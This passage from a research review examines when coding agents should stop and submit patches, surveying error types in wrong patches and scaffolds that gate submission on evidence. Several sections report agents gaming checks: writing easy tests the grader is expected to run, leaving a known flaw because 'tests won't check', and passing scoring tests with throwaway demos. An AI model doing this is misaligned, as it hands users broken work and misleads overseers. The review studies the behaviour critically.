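| BFCL, single calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

In Wu and colleagues' headline result, VRR-Stop scored 72.2%, which is 60.6 percentage points above the 11.6% scored by a loop that must revise every answer five times from a corrupted problem. Compared with submitting the first answer, VRR-Stop gained 2.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 4.8).

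Revision clearly paid off only in the first row. In that row, the repairer fixed 42% of wrong answers in the first round and broke 2% of right ones, so the break-even point was 0.95. VRR-Stop captured most of the gain, but five forced revisions did better. By the fifth round, the fix probability had dropped to about 3%, presumably because only the hard errors remained. A rule that relies on first-round estimates will therefore overestimate how much later revisions help.

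With Llama-3-8B, VRR-Stop did serious harm because its estimates were wrong. The verifier rejected 61% of right answers, but the calibration had estimated 8%. As a result, VRR-Stop cut the odds that an answer was right to about an eighth after each rejection, when it should have left them almost unchanged, and the loop kept revising answers that were already right. VRR-Guard avoided nearly all of this harm.

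The rule also fails when revision helps at first and then starts to do harm. In another mathematics test, Wu and colleagues limited the length of first drafts, so early revisions mostly completed unfinished answers. Correctness rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds. They then corrupted the repairer's copy of the problem, and when revision was forced to continue, correctness fell to 12% by the sixth round. VRR-Stop ended at 69%, while stopping after the second round would have given 87%.

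The study's only coding benchmark is MBPP, with 150 short problems. VRR-Stop solved 53.3% of them in the ordinary setting and 49.3% in the stress test. A version of the rule that used the true probabilities scored the same, so estimation errors did not lower the score overall, but this does not show that the revisions improved the programs. The study did not test VRR-Stop on repository repairs. To use it there, a team would first need labelled examples of its own agent's revisions to estimate how often they fix a patch and how often they break one.

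## Errors that recur in wrong submissions

Benchmark results rarely show what is wrong with a failed patch. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a repair agent that left 126 SWE-bench Verified tasks unresolved. In 115 of them, the patch applied cleanly but did not make the hidden tests for the bug pass, and in 6 it broke something that had worked. The first category, "wrong fix", covers 91% of the failures, so it is little help in designing a better check. Identifying the errors requires reading the patches, and researchers who have done so keep finding a few kinds.

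### Misread requirements and misunderstood code

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, traced wrong patches to false statements in the models' written reasoning. They ran four open models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and got 188 wrong patches. For each patch, they wrote an edit that made it pass the hidden tests and meet the stated requirements, then searched the model's reasoning for false statements that could explain the defects.

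At least one error was identified for 127 of the 188 patches (68%), with 182 errors in total. Of these, 69 were about how the existing code behaves, 61 about what the task requires, and 50 about whether the planned fix would work.

One submission misread a requirement to reserve certain tags for privileged users in NodeBB, a forum program. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash considered whether these tags should be case-sensitive, wrote "Probably exact" and moved on. But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so with this patch an ordinary user can create the reserved tag "locked" by typing LOCKED. A self-test based on the same guess would pass. The hidden tests did not cover this case, so the patch must have failed them for another reason.

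About 5.5% of the models' statements about requirements were false, compared with 13.5% of their statements about existing code. SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail, so models may misread requirements more often when the task description is vague. In most of the false statements about requirements, the model applied a requirement to more or fewer cases than it should have.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the link between false statements and defects by replaying each run up to submission and sending the agent a message correcting one false statement. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases. This shows that the agents could fix these defects, but it is weaker evidence that the false statements caused them, because the correction also points the agent to the faulty code.

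Correcting one false statement resolved the whole task in only 21 cases. Many patches had other defects, and even correcting every such statement in a run resolved only 22 of the 188 failures. A scaffold also can't simply refuse to submit when it finds a false statement, because 97% of the successful runs contained them too.

A model can also misread the specification when it writes tests, before it has written any code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone. The suites accepted the developers' correct code in only 30–56% of cases, though some rejections may concern details the specification left open. In FeatureArc, too, wrong logic or a misread specification caused most of the failures that self-tests missed despite covering every criterion.

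Wrong tests can also lead an agent to break correct code, though Yu, Li and colleagues found this uncommon. In their test-first agent, 3–8% of failures, depending on the model, came from changing correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropping a valid test to suit wrong code.

### Fixes at some of the places that need them

A bug often has to be fixed in several places. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libhl, a library of data structures. One of its functions leaked memory because it failed to release a reference at two points. GPT-4o added the release only at the first.

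The study covered 212 small changes from the history of eight C projects. GPT-4o and two smaller models received the source file and the developers' description of the change, and wrote one version of the function each. They could not run the code or revise it. The researchers then inspected every patch by hand and judged 143 of GPT-4o's patches wrong:

| What was wrong with GPT-4o's patch | Patches | Share |
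|---|---|---|
| The attempted solution did not work | 76 | 53% |
| It used undeclared names, so it did not compile | 29 | 20% |
| It changed nothing | 15 | 10% |
| It fixed only some of the places | 14 | 10% |
| It deleted unrelated code | 9 | 6% |

Twelve of the 14 partial fixes were in one project, FFmpeg, so the 10% figure may not apply to other projects. The models are also weak by current standards, and an agent that can run a compiler would catch most of the undeclared names.

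Partial fixes usually compile, and a project's existing tests may not detect them. In FFmpeg, all 56 of the GPT-4o patches that the researchers could test passed the project's suite, but they judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches correct. At least 46 of the 56 passing patches were therefore wrong. Developers often commit a fix without adding a test for it, and the suite then doesn't check the new behaviour.

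Stronger agents make partial fixes too. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 rewrite ten Linux utilities. One was `less`, which displays text a page at a time. A security audit of the new version led to a fix for a file-descriptor leak, where the program opens a file and never closes it. The next audit found three more code paths with the same fault, and a later audit found another.

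A fix can also cover only some of the inputs that cause the problem. In a SWE-bench Pro task for Teleport, a program that manages access to servers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to write code that detects when a database is unreachable. Its code searched the error message for "connection refused", and the model concluded that this check was enough, but the database driver words its timeout messages differently.

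Partial fixes like these can pass even a test that the original buggy code fails, if the test covers only the repaired place or the error message the agent had in mind. The agent then has good evidence that it fixed something, but no evidence about the remaining places.

### Names and types that don't match

Another kind of error appears when other code uses the patch. In FeatureArc, agents caused 228 failures in which the hidden tests did not compile, and 61.4% of these came from missing names, wrong types or duplicate declarations. About three quarters of the missing names were in a specification the agent had received. The agent's own tests can miss a wrong name because they call the function by whatever name the agent gave it.

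Sometimes the agent plans correctly but makes a mistake while editing. In a SWE-bench Pro task for Open Library, a book catalogue, DeepSeek-V3.2 planned to move several functions to a new module. It deleted one of them, solr_update, from the old module and imported it from the new one, but never added it there, so two test modules failed to load. Unlike a misread requirement, this error is easy to catch, because loading the changed modules exposes it.

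### Options that a program accepts and ignores

A program can also accept options that have no effect, so it appears to have features it lacks. Shafique and colleagues found eleven such options in the rewritten `less`. The program read and stored each option's value but never used it.

These options survived a much stricter process than a single passing self-test:

1. An agent turned the utility's manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, adding public tests where they existed.
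2. It planned the program, and a second agent criticised the plan.
3. It implemented the checklist item by item until all the tests passed and every item was either done or explicitly deferred.
4. A fresh agent audited the program against the manual and sent it back if anything was missing.
5. Another fresh agent looked for security faults, and each repair went back through step 4.

The problems with the eleven options went undetected through four rounds of audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed the output. The design had correctly stated that several options needed a mechanism for scrolling in small steps, but the agent never built it.

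The rewritten make, a tool that builds other programs, had larger gaps. It passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Adding them took about another week. In grep, which searches text, four audits, the agents' tests and the original project's test suite all failed to catch a missing option.

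The audits may have missed so much because the auditing agents, though they started with fresh contexts, worked from the same manual, checklist and tests as the agent that wrote the program. Building real software was a check that did not depend on any of these. Audits could also introduce errors. In one, the auditing agent wrongly concluded that grep should reject a negative limit on matching lines, which the manual defines as no limit. The coding agent changed the program accordingly, and the change was reversed in the next audit.

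Shafique and colleagues nevertheless found the finished programs at least as reliable as the human versions in most cases. They tested both by *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large amounts of random or mutated input. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human versions and 5 in the rewrites.

But their fuzzing counted only crashes and hangs, so it could not detect an option that does nothing. A missing feature can even improve a program's fuzzing result. The human version of dash, a command shell, crashed on an unusual construct that the rewritten version rejects as a syntax error. The rewritten file-transfer program avoided another crash because it discards non-English characters that the original accepts. The results therefore show that these programs rarely crash, but don't establish that they are complete. The results also come from a single workflow, in which people supervised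 the work and resolved ambiguities.

Related errors appear in other projects, though no rate is available. In a task for Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to reject invalid database settings. The submission relied on the existing code to call the method, but that code checks only the top-level sections of the configuration, so invalid settings still got through. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which agents with access to the scoring tests passed them by putting the tested behaviour in a throwaway demo, while the library they were supposed to build was unused or missing.

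### Untested edge cases

Patches can also fail on inputs that the existing tests don't cover. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an audit of patches that had passed every SWE-bench Verified test. A model wrote new tests to distinguish each patch from the official fix, and a test counted only if the patch failed it and the official fix passed. The paper reports that the audit overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but it calculates this figure by subtracting one pass rate from another. If those rates cover all tasks, the actual share of passing patches overturned is higher.

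The stronger tests by Yu, Cao and colleagues had rejected 19.8% of passing patches on the same benchmark. Both methods use the developers' fix as the standard, so they may also reject patches that handle an unspecified case in a different but reasonable way.

An agent's instructions can discourage it from testing edge cases. Yu, Li and colleagues prompted their test-first agent to focus on "canonical usage rather than obscure edge cases". Later in the prompt, they asked whether its tests were comprehensive, but the first instruction may still have contributed to the gaps in the tests.

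*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes another possible reason, based on Fu's experience training and evaluating such agents. The agent guesses in its reasoning which tests an evaluator will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones and ends the run as soon as they pass. Fu attributes this to training that encourages models to satisfy the grader they expect, so an agent that expects a shallow check treats passing one as finishing the task.

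Fu, a practitioner, reports that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models, but doesn't count how often it happens. Wang, Huang and colleagues describe two runs that fit this account. In one, the model left a known flaw in a JavaScript function for the browser qutebrowser because "tests won't check", and the patch passed the hidden tests.

In an honest wrong submission, the agent mistakes weak evidence for proof that its code works. This differs from deliberately exploiting a weakness in the scorer, for example by hard-coding the expected test results.

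### Earlier mistakes built upon

An agent can carry out a new request correctly and still submit wrong code because the new code relies on an earlier mistake. In one FeatureArc task, the agent first has to write a function that starts a run and returns its identifier, and then a second function that calls the first and waits for the run to finish. If the first function returns the wrong identifier, the second will wait for the wrong run even if its own code is correct.

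Wang, Wu and colleagues found that earlier defects contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages. These defects fully explained the failure in 47.1% of all failed later stages and partly explained it in another 25.9%. Only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage ended with a fully working feature.

It was much less common for a later edit to break a feature that had worked. This happened in 7.3% of the runs in which every stage had passed its own tests for new behaviour. That figure isn't comparable with BOBA's 24%, which is the share of wrong submissions that broke only older tests.

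*SlopCodeBench* (2026) also has agents extend their own programs, across 196 checkpoints in 36 problems. The best of 15 agents passed 14.8% of the checkpoints, and none solved a whole problem. Inherited mistakes could explain part of these low scores, but so could the difficulty of the tasks. In BOBA, models failed less often when they started from the developers' code than when they started from their own code with undetected errors, which is better evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

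### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

*Pull requests* are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline. Rejected ones might show whether these errors also occur outside benchmarks. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of a sample of 654 rejected pull requests from 2025, with 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from human developers.

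Bugs or broken compatibility were the main stated reason for rejecting 1.1% of the agents' rejected pull requests (about six cases) and 0.9% of the humans' (about one), too few to compare. Nobody gave a reason for 69.0% of the agents' rejections and 62.4% of the humans'. The most common stated reason was that the project had chosen another solution. For agents, the next most common was inactivity. One agent, Devin, closes its own pull requests after a period without activity.

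*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes a much larger share of rejections to agent errors than Nakashima and colleagues do. Of 353 rejected pull requests, 126 (35.7%) had an observable agent failure, 110 were rejected because of the project's workflow, and 117 had no visible reason. The gap remains when unexplained rejections are excluded from both studies, with agent failures at 53% and Nakashima and colleagues' bugs and broken compatibility at about 4%. The agent-failure category is probably broader.

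*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two further studies that also disagree. One attributes most rejections to abandoned reviews, duplicates and failing builds or tests. The other finds that functional failures are the main cause among rejected pull requests with review comments. Rejections can't be used to measure how often agents submit wrong code, because many have nothing to do with correctness and maintainers may accept code whose errors they haven't noticed.

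### How the errors compare

Misreadings, partial fixes, mismatched names, untested edge cases and inherited mistakes appear in more than one benchmark or set of projects. The count of unused options comes from one program in one study, although similar errors appear in the Flipt case and in *Building to the Test*.

The studies define their categories differently, so their percentages can't be added up or ranked. FeatureArc puts misread specifications and wrong logic in one category, and partial work and missed cases in another. Wang, Huang and colleagues count false statements, and one patch can have several. No study has tested every stopping rule against every kind of error, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from how each error escapes a check.

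| Error | Where counted | Share | Stopping rules it can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread requirement | SWE-bench Pro; FeatureArc | 34% of 182 false statements linked to defects; 54.4% of 239 failures after a passing self-test, including wrong logic | Self-tests pass, once or repeatedly; reviewers or repeated answers agree on the same misreading |
| Misunderstood existing code | SWE-bench Pro | 38% of the same 182 statements | Self-tests pass without exercising the assumption; a reviewer approves without running the code |
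| Partial fix | C commits; FeatureArc | 10% of GPT-4o's 143 wrong patches; 24.3% of the same 239 failures, including missed cases | Supplied tests or self-tests pass because they reach only the repaired places |
| Mismatched names or types | FeatureArc; C commits | 61.4% of 228 build failures caused by agents; 20% of GPT-4o's 143 wrong patches, undeclared names only | Self-tests pass because they use the agent's own names |
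| Option accepted but unused | Rewrite of less | 11 options, no rate | Self-tests pass because they check only that the program accepts the option; audits find nothing more |
| Untested edge case | SWE-bench Verified, two audits | 26.8% and 19.8% of patches that passed the original tests | Supplied tests or self-tests pass because they lack the failing input |
| Earlier mistake built upon | FeatureArc | 72.9% of failed later stages | Self-tests pass because they cover only the new request; the patch stays unchanged |

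## Rules that demand better evidence before submission

A passing test or an approval is often weak evidence that a patch is correct, so a scaffold can require more evidence before it lets an agent submit. Several recent systems do this, and some solve more tasks than the agents they build on. But a higher solve rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrong submissions, because a rule can also cause runs that would have ended without a patch to submit a wrong one.

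### Holding back an edit until the agent has looked around

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, describe ECLoop, a program that sits between the agent and the repository. It intervenes only when the agent makes a *commitment* (a source code edit or a submission). The agent can always read files, search and run diagnostic commands.

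1. Before the run, the agent's own model reads the issue and an outline of the repository. It lists what the agent should observe before each type of commitment, such as the callers of a function before an edit to that function, or the available tests before submission.
2. ECLoop links each condition to particular functions, classes or files, and drops any condition that it can't check.
3. After each command, fixed rules compare the record of the run with the conditions, without calling a model. ECLoop then shows the agent the conditions that remain unmet.
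4. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, ECLoop checks the conditions for that action. If any is unmet, it holds the action and tells the agent what is missing.
5. After three holds on the same commitment, ECLoop lets it proceed and records the unmet conditions.

Suppose an agent tries to change a function that formats prices after reading only that function. ECLoop finds two callers in the repository, neither of which the agent has opened, and holds the edit until the agent has displayed both.

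Conditions like these could prevent some partial fixes and mismatched names, because they make the agent look at related code. They are less likely to prevent a misread requirement. ECLoop checks only that the agent saw something, not that it understood it, and the same model that may have misread the issue also writes the conditions. If the issue is vague, the model may also leave out important conditions.

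The limit of three holds keeps an agent from getting stuck on a condition it can't meet, but it also weakens the rule. If a bug has already been fixed, as in FixedBench, the agent can't reproduce it. A condition that requires a reproduction would then block three attempts to edit the code and allow the fourth.

### ECLoop's effect on solve rates

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each task once per set-up. They first used mini-SWE-agent, then repeated the experiment in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent.

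| Scaffold and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the four net improvements. In mini-SWE-agent, each model failed nine tasks with ECLoop that it had solved without it. Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to the fallback, which let an unsupported action through after three holds. Even without ECLoop, a second run would probably have failed some tasks that the first run solved.

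By contrast, the solve rate fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 points for MiniMax-M2.5 with Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and revises its own finished patch up to three times.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop's parts by removing them one at a time on 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini. The full system solved 68 tasks. It solved 63 when the agent could no longer see the list of unmet conditions, and 58 when the agent saw the list but ECLoop no longer held any action. It also solved 58 when a plain-language summary replaced the structured conditions. These differences are rough because each task was run only once, but they suggest that advice alone achieves less than a rule that can hold an action. Xu and Wu's feedback on uninformative self-tests was also only advice, and it had no clear effect on repair success.

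The experiment did not measure the effect of holding edits separately from the effect of holding submissions, so ECLoop may help mainly because the agent writes a better patch in the first place, rather than because it stops at a better moment.

Xu and colleagues report solve rates but not wrong submissions. In mini-SWE-agent, unsolved tasks fell from 219 to 160 for GPT-5-mini and from 121 to 97 for MiniMax-M2.5. These counts are upper limits on wrong submissions, since some unsolved runs may have ended without a patch. It would also help to know how many failures went through the fallback. If patches with unmet conditions are usually wrong, a scaffold could decline to submit them.

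### Choosing the next step by its expected value

Unlike ECLoop, the controller that Papamarkou and colleagues built estimates whether a patch is right. It uses the estimate to decide whether to run another check, revise the patch, verify it or stop.

As before, b is the probability that the current candidate is right. A check passes a fraction s of right candidates and a fraction f of wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is right by s/f, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f).

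A revision changes b according to the fix and break probabilities. VRR-Stop makes similar updates, but it submits once another revision would no longer help, even if b is low. Papamarkou and colleagues' controller can also give up on a task.

"Verification" here means running the benchmark's scoring tests, at a cost C. A correct candidate then yields a reward R and a wrong one yields nothing, so verifying is worth bR − C on average, while stopping without verifying is worth zero. In ordinary use, the nearest equivalent would be a slow, complete test run or a careful human review.

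This example reuses the invented supplied tests, with b = 0.6, s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, and the same fix and break probabilities of 20% and 5%. A right solution earns 100, running the tests costs 2 and a revision costs 10. The table gives the expected value of four plans at three verification costs.

| Plan | Verification costs 5 | Verification costs 50 | Verification costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify now | 55 | 10 | −30 |
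| Run the supplied tests, verify only after a pass | 51.6 | 20.5 | −7.1 |
| Revise, then verify | 50 | 5 | −35 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When verification costs 50, the controller should run the tests. If they pass, b rises to 0.83 and verification is worth 32.6. If they fail, b falls to 0.10 and the controller should stop, because a revision would raise b only to 0.27. When verification costs 5, the tests aren't worth running. When it costs 90, the controller should give up immediately, because even a pass would leave b below 0.90, where verification breaks even.

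The same arithmetic applies to submission without a verifier. If verifying deducts 90 and a right patch earns 100, the expected payoff is the same as for submitting when a right patch earns 10 and a wrong one loses 90. In both cases the controller should go ahead only if b is above 0.90.

### When simpler rules do as well

Papamarkou and colleagues tested two versions of the controller. One looks a single step ahead and treats a revision as if it were a first attempt. The other plans up to three steps ahead and uses measured probabilities that a revision will fix wrong code or break correct code. Both could check whether the code parses, run the public tests, and get a one-word verdict from Claude Haiku 4.5.

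The eight baselines were:

- verify every candidate
- write three candidates and verify them all
- verify only if the code parses
- verify only if the public tests pass
- verify only if Haiku approves
- verify only if all three checks pass
- Self-Refine, with verification after each revision
- Reflexion, which also gives the model notes on its past failures

The comparison covered 54 combinations of six models and nine benchmarks. Papamarkou and colleagues replayed their controllers' decisions on three patches per task that the models had already written. A "revision" therefore meant taking the next stored patch.

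The best policy depended mostly on the ratio of verification cost to reward, C/R. Below about 0.1, verifying everything was best. Between about 0.1 and 1, verifying after the code passed the public tests did as well as the controllers or slightly better, provided those tests were informative. The controllers did best when the ratio was around 1 or higher.

That last result is weaker evidence for the controllers than it seems. When the verification cost C equals the reward R for a correct solution, bR − C can't be positive for any b, so the best policy is to stop immediately. Most of the baselines still verify something and end with a net loss.

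The SWE-bench results appear to have the same explanation. Each verification there deducted 90 points, and the controllers beat "always verify" by 43 to 75 points per task in all 12 combinations. If a fraction p of candidates is right, always verifying scores 100p − 90 per task and stopping at once scores zero, so stopping at once gains 90 − 100p. All 12 published gains fit this formula, with p between 15% and 47%. The controllers therefore probably stopped at once on every task. That is sensible with such a large deduction, but it doesn't show that they can identify correct patches.

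On the 42 combinations with short programs, verification used few resources and the differences were smaller. The one-step controller did worse than always verifying on 18 of them, by up to 19.4 points. Planning further ahead removed most of this loss. On MBPP+ and HumanEval+, the one-step controller matched always verifying on all 12 combinations, while the public-test rule did better on five and worse on seven.

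Running the scoring tests for a short function took a median of 0.02 to 0.3 seconds, while Haiku took a second or more to give a verdict. When tests run this fast, a team with a good final test suite should simply run it.

Papamarkou and colleagues report utility, which combines solved tasks and costs, but they don't report wrong releases. In their set-up, a wrong candidate can't count as a success because only a candidate that passes verification earns the reward. The controllers avoid wasted verification rather than wrong releases.

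### How informative each check was

A controller of this kind is limited by how well its checks separate right candidates from wrong ones. Papamarkou and colleagues measured this for each check as s − f, the rate at which it passes right candidates minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. The gap is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that passes both equally often. The ranges below cover the six models.

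| Benchmark | Code parses | Public tests | Haiku's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, all levels | −0.05 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.99 | −0.10 to 0.67 |
| MBPP+ | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.27 to 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.44 |
| HumanEvalFix | 0.01 to 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.98 | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| SWE-bench Lite and Verified | 0.09 to 0.83 | none | 0.00 to 0.80 |

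No check was reliable everywhere. The public tests were nearly perfect on LiveCodeBench's easier problems and almost useless for GPT-5-mini on MBPP+. Haiku's verdict was a strong signal on HumanEvalFix, where the model must repair a short faulty function, but on some LiveCodeBench problems Haiku approved wrong programs slightly more often than right ones.

On SWE-bench, the parsing check was surprisingly informative for some models, presumably because many of their wrong patches contained broken files. An agent that runs its code would find such errors itself, so the check would help less with its remaining mistakes.

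A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by s/f, so two checks with the same gap can raise the odds by very different amounts. A check that passes every right candidate and half of the wrong ones has a gap of 0.5, and a pass doubles the odds. A check that passes 55% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones also has a gap of 0.5, but a pass multiplies the odds by 11. For a rule that must avoid wrong submissions, the second check is far more useful, even though it rejects nearly half of the correct code.

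Combining several checks can give a better estimate than any one of them, but multiplying their effects overstates the evidence if they miss the same errors. In a separate experiment, Papamarkou and colleagues ranked gpt-oss-20b's programs for medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems by how likely they were to be right. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one, b scored 0.87 on average. The model's own probability for the generated code and the share of checks passed each scored 0.80. These ranking results support the method better than the utility results do, because a scaffold could use such a ranking to withhold the most doubtful programs.

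### Submitting when a failing check starts to pass

A test that failed on earlier code and now passes is better evidence than an ordinary pass, because the test detected a problem in the earlier code. *JevCoder* (Zhang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) bases a submission rule on this. Jev is a commercial model that answers fixed questions with probabilities, without explanations.

After each test or reproduction script, Jev assigns probabilities to six descriptions of the result. If "check now passes" is the most likely and has a probability of at least 0.5, the program submits the current patch without asking the coding model. Before submitting, it confirms that the patch is not empty and hasn't changed since Jev's assessment. Runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash used this rule.

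Zhang and colleagues also asked Jev directly whether a patch would pass the official tests. It ranked a correct patch above a wrong one only 56–60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was much better at detecting that a check had gone from failing to passing, which is visible in the output.

But that change did not predict correctness well either. In 400 ordinary Gemini runs, 156 met the submission rule, and 43 of those (28%) failed the official grading. The failure rate was 32% across all runs and 24% among runs that delivered a patch. Runs that need a reproduction test may involve harder bugs, and 16 of the 156 had source edits after meeting the rule that could have changed the outcome. Even so, a rule that required this evidence would still have allowed many wrong patches.

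The full JevCoder workflow also suggests relevant code at the start of a run and types of action during it. On 400 tasks, it cut the coding models' token use by 22–51%. Solve rates rose by 1.0 point for DeepSeek, 1.8 for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.8 for Gemini, though all three increases could be due to chance.

For Gemini, the published figures allow a count of wrong submissions:

| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 400 tasks | Ordinary runs | JevCoder |
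|---|---|---|
| Runs that delivered a patch | 359 | 382 |
| Right patches | 273 | 284 |
| Wrong patches | 86 | 98 |
| Wrong share of delivered patches | 24.0% | 25.7% |

JevCoder delivered 23 more patches, a net increase of 11 right and 12 wrong. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it shows that the solve rate and the number of wrong submissions can rise together. The program submitted 133 of Gemini's patches automatically, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of those were wrong.

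Qwen3.8-27B used a different rule. When Jev judged twice in a row that the proposed command would add nothing new, the program sent a reminder, and after four such judgements it submitted the current patch. In a test on 72 tasks, this reduced token use by 1.26 million per task, and the number solved stayed at 27. But being stuck is not evidence that a patch is right. To reduce wrong submissions, a scaffold could end those runs at the same point without submitting anything.

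### Refusing to record unsupported work as done

A scaffold can also keep the agent from declaring its work finished. In *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a task moves to a state such as "tested" or "done" only after software has checked the evidence for that step. The evidence must be recent and belong to the exact version of the code, which rules out the outdated test results that Gao and colleagues studied. "Proof" here means evidence that the software accepts, not a mathematical proof that the program is correct.

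Huang and colleagues do count one form of wrong release, code that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. They planted problems in 1,800 trials per condition. Wrong releases occurred 31 times with a simple loop, 14 times with computing effort similar to the gate's but no enforced review, and 2 times with the gate. Most of the drop from 14 to 2 therefore seems to come from making the review binding.

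The counts are low in every condition, and the trials come from only 24 tasks and one family of models. The counts also leave out how much correct work the gate held back, so a rule that released almost nothing would score well.

*LoopSkill* (2026) describes a gateway that rejects a status change if the request is outdated or lacks the required evidence. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) allows a final claim of success only if the corresponding check ran and passed. Deng proves that the system then never reports a false success, assuming the check is sound. If the check accepts wrong code, the agent can still submit that code with a valid record of a passing check.

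### What a ceiling on wrong releases would need

None of these designs guarantees a limit on errors, such as "at most 5% of submissions will be wrong". To guarantee one, the scaffold must be able to decline to submit a patch. If an agent ends 30% of its runs with a wrong patch and the scaffold must submit every patch, no test of the final patch can lower that 30%. But a rule that always declines meets any limit, so the share of tasks on which a rule submits also matters.

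Setting a ceiling on the error rate also requires past tasks with known outcomes. Suppose a team fixes its rule in advance, for instance "submit only with a bug-discriminating test and a reviewer's approval", and applies it to past tasks that have hidden tests. To conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of submissions are wrong, the team needs 59 submissions with no errors, or 93 with one error. If the true rate is 8% and the promised ceiling is 10%, it would need around 600 submissions. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and the rule would allow submissions on only some of them. Trying many rules and keeping the best requires even more data, because one of them may look good by luck.

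The past tasks must also resemble the future ones. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports on checks that decide whether an agent's work is complete. The checks accepted no faulty work from one family of planted faults but accepted 14 of 60 cases (23%) from another. A ceiling based only on the first family would have been far too low for the second.

A change of model, a new repository or a vaguer style of issue could have the same effect. The checks can also weaken over time. *Bounded Loops* describes a check that still runs after the surrounding code has changed but no longer tests anything important. A check that accepts everything draws no complaints, so it is harder to notice than one that rejects good work. *Bounded Loops* therefore proposes running each check against a fixed set of faulty examples as the repository changes.

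### Acting only when similar past cases went well

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, show how a system can combine these requirements. They tested it on six collections of multiple-choice questions, not on code. Three models debate each question for up to four rounds:

1. After each round, the system averages the models' probabilities for each answer. It records the leading answer's probability and its lead over the runner-up.
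2. It finds the k past debates that looked most similar at the same round, and calculates how often the leading answer was right.
3. It lowers that share to allow for sampling error and for differences between the past cases and the current one.
4. If the lowered value reaches a set threshold, it gives the answer. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the last round the system passes the question to a person.

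The user sets a ceiling β on the chance that the system answers a question and is wrong. Wang and colleagues divide it into three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

Here δ covers the chance that the calibration data are misleading, ε covers the information lost by summarising a debate in two numbers, and α is the remaining risk. The system answers only when its lower estimate of correctness is at least 1 − α. With δ set to 3% and ε to 2%, a ceiling of 20% leaves α at 15%, so the lower estimate must be at least 85%.

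The allowance for sampling error shrinks as k, the number of similar past cases, grows. With the paper's settings, it is 15 percentage points for 128 cases and 7.7 points for 512, the largest number used. For a ceiling of 20%, at least 93% of the 512 most similar cases must have been right, before any allowance for differences. For a ceiling of 10%, the lower estimate must reach 95%. Even 512 right answers out of 512 give a lower estimate of 92.3%, so the system would always defer. To submit an answer, it would need about 1,200 similar cases, all of them right.

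This is far more than the 59 submissions in the earlier example. The method estimates reliability separately for each kind of case, allows for several rounds and values of k, and uses a conservative error formula. A coding team could use less demanding mathematics, but it would still need more data to get a more detailed estimate.

The ceiling applies to all questions, including those the system passes on. Among the answers it actually gives, the error rate can be higher, up to

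α + ε + δ / (share answered).

With a ceiling of 20%, this limit is 23% if the system answers half of the questions and 47% if it answers a tenth. Someone who receives only the submitted work would care more about this second limit.

On the benchmarks where the system answered a substantial share of the questions, it answered up to 84% of them, and up to about 96% of its answers were right. On harder benchmarks it mostly deferred. Its errors used only 9–12% of the error budget, partly because of how Wang and colleagues set that budget. They multiplied the models' ordinary error rate by a number between 0.25 and 5, chosen to keep use of the budget at or below 10% on training data. Any multiple above 1 allows more errors than the models would make if they answered every question after the final round.

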